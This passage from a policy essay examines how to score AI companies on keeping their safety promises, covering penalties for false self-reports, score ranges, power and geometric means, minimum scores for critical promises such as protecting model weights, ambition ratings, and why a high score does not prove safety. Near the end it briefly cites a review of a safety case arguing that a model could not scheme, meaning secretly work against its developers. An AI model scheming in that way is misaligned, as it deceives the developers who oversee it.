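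It would help to have a harsher rule under which a company caught making one false claim lost its points on all its self-reported promises. For a company with ten such promises, each worth 0.10, lying about one would then lower its score on average if the chance of exposure were above 13%.

Engineers have tried for decades to put numbers on safety cases, with discouraging results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA study, reviewed twelve ways of calculating how much confidence such an argument deserves. For nine of them, it found examples that produced implausible answers. For two of the other three, the published papers had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could replicate. Most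 of the methods' inventors had supported them with a plausible example, not an experiment or a historical study.

The two labs are also fictional, so they can't show that the scoring method works. To test it, reviewers could score a large number of promises now, then check in a few years whether companies were more likely to break the ones with low scores. If they weren't, the reviewers should change the discounts or drop the formula.

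Until then, a published range would show readers how much of a score depends on unverified claims. The lower end counts only what an assigned auditor has confirmed. The upper end assumes that everything the company says is true, but still allows for weakened promises. Lab A's range is 0.20 to 0.60 and Lab B's is 0.33 to 0.50. Lab A may well be doing more, but readers can be surer of what Lab B is doing. The ranges don't remove the arbitrariness, since somebody still has to choose the topics and their weights.

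### An average can hide a fatal gap

A company that scores 1.0 on twenty promises and 0 on the twenty-first averages 0.95, even if the twenty-first was to protect its model weights from theft. In several of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, strong evidence elsewhere similarly masks evidence that is missing or unfavourable. The OECD handbook also warns that a composite score can disguise serious failings.

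Identical totals have already hidden a difference between two AI companies in a scorecard by Wang and colleagues. Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7% for keeping their White House commitments, but Amazon met one of the three indicators on protecting model weights and Meta met none. Since the scorecard mostly measures disclosure, Meta's zero doesn't prove that its security is poor.

One way to limit this is to change the type of average. da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

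average = (mean of xᵖ)^(1/p)

Here x stands for the individual scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and a good score can fully make up for a bad one. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for three scores is the cube root of their product. As p approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

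The geometric mean ranks Lab B above Lab A whatever the evidence factors are, unless self-reports count in full (s = 1), in which case the two labs tie. Lab A's three scores multiply to 0.12 × c × s, and Lab B's multiply to 0.12 × c.

But the geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. In da Silva Vieira and colleagues' example, a country with the worst environmental results and another with the worst social results tied for last place, which hid how different their failures were. A company with thirty promises would score zero overall if it failed completely at one of them, however minor. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* kept the ordinary average, partly on the grounds that letting strengths offset weaknesses is vital while the field is young.

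A minimum score for a few critical promises avoids this. Reviewers would choose in advance promises whose failure nobody could undo, such as protecting model weights or stopping at a danger threshold. If a critical promise scored below 0.2, the company's overall score could not exceed that promise's score.

Lab A scores 0.05 on its promise to pause, so its overall score drops from 0.38 to 0.05. Lab B scores 0.25 on its promise and keeps its overall score of 0.42. Lab A would stay in the ranking, as da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend, because a company that expected a bad result might fail on purpose if failing removed it.

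Lab A could recover by letting an assigned auditor check its preparations. If the auditor confirmed them, the promise would score 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4, or 0.20, which just meets the minimum. Lab A's average would rise to 0.43, slightly above Lab B's. Lab A could do this without restoring the three conditions it removed, so reviewers might also require at least half of every critical promise to remain in force.

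The minimum is another invented number. If it were 0.3, Lab B would also fail, and its score would drop to 0.25. The drop is also severe for a company that narrowly misses the minimum. Using a minimum may still be better than using an average in which good reports can make up for stolen model weights, provided reviewers also publish the score without the minimum.

### Easy promises, and companies that make many of them

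Suppose Lab C promises only to publish one blog post a year about safety. It publishes the post, an assigned auditor confirms this, and Lab C scores 1.0, which puts it at the top of the ranking of all labs.

Reviewers therefore need a separate rating for ambition, meaning how much a company's promises would require of it if it kept them all. The ratings of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues come close to measuring this, and they also show which promises companies haven't made. For example, seven of the twelve frameworks got 0% for involving internal auditors. A score for keeping promises can't reflect that gap, because there is no promise to rate.

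Publishing ambition and the main score side by side is more useful than multiplying them. Suppose Lab B's ambition is 0.6 and Lab C's is 0.05. The products are 0.25 and 0.05, which puts the two labs in a sensible order. But a third lab with an ambition of only 0.25 would also get 0.25 if it fully kept its promises. A customer might trust that lab and avoid Lab B, while a legislator might prefer Lab B's promises as the model for a law.

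A related objection is that companies can score lower under this method because they promise more. Suppose one lab fully keeps seven promises and completely fails at three, while another makes three promises and keeps them all. The first averages 0.70 and the second 1.0, although the first has kept more promises. Adding a worthwhile promise can also lower a company's average. If Lab B adds a fourth promise that scores 0.2 because work on it has only just begun, its average drops from 0.42 to 0.36.

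Ambition ratings help with this, and so does reporting the total alongside the average. The totals in the example are 7.0 and 3.0. Reviewers could also leave a new promise out of the average for its first year, as long as they list it. The total shouldn't replace the average, because a company could increase its total by making dozens of trivial promises.

The method would reward companies for withdrawing promises if reviewers removed those promises from the table. If Lab A withdrew its promise to pause and the reviewer deleted that row, its average would rise from 0.38 to 0.55. If the reviewer kept the row and set its durability to 0, the average would fall only to 0.37, because the promise already had a low score. Using the minimum score penalizes withdrawal more, because withdrawing a critical promise would reduce the overall score to zero.

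A score of zero may be too harsh for a company that withdraws a promise for a good reason, such as new evidence that a safeguard does harm. A reviewer could accept a replacement that is at least as strong and treat the original promise as still in force. The company should have to publish its reasons first, and someone other than the company should judge whether the replacement is as strong.

### A high score isn't proof of safety

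This objection is the hardest to answer by changing the formula. A lab can keep every promise and still be dangerous, because its promises may not cover the danger or the measures it promised may not be enough.

Averages are particularly misleading about safety because many safety arguments need every part to hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of an argument that a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. It gives three supporting claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. The average is 77%, but the chance that all three are true is 43% if the claims are independent, and could be as low as 30% if they are related in the least favourable way.

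That part of the argument has seven components. Barrett and colleagues calculate that a company would need to be about 99.3% confident in each one to be 95% confident in the conclusion. They doubt that companies could reach this level, especially for claims about the future, and a full safety case would have many more components. They still think the exercise is worthwhile, because estimating the numbers can improve the argument.

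Multiplying the two labs' scores wouldn't turn them into probabilities of safety. Lab B's 0.60 for publishing tests means that it published 60% of what it promised, whether the results were reassuring or alarming. Its 0.42 doesn't mean that it keeps 42% of its promises either, because that score includes discounts for weak evidence.

A careful published argument can also be wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's case that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or secretly work against its developers' intentions. The outside reviewers found important gaps in the case, which they attributed to the state of the field rather than to a failing specific to the company. If Google DeepMind had promised only to publish such a case, it could have scored 1.0 even though the case didn't establish that the model was unable to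 scheme.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that become rubber stamps. They compare AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because planes don't crash in tests. An AI safety case that starts when the model is ready for release leaves out those earlier decisions, as would a scorecard that covered only promises about release.

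Three changes would make a high score harder to misuse:

- **An expiry date.** The score lapses when the company starts using a much more capable model, including one that it uses only internally.
- **A list of uncovered dangers.** Reviewers name the serious risks that none of the company's promises addresses, and print the list beside the score.
- **A critic.** Someone outside the company has the job of arguing that the score is too high. Barrett and colleagues recommend this for safety cases, and describe an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of launching by accident. A person who took part credited this partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

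With these changes, the entry for Lab B might read: "Promise-keeping 0.42 (range 0.33 to 0.50), ambition 0.6, effect of the pledge unknown, no promise on model weights, valid until its next major model." Many journalists would probably still report only the 0.42.
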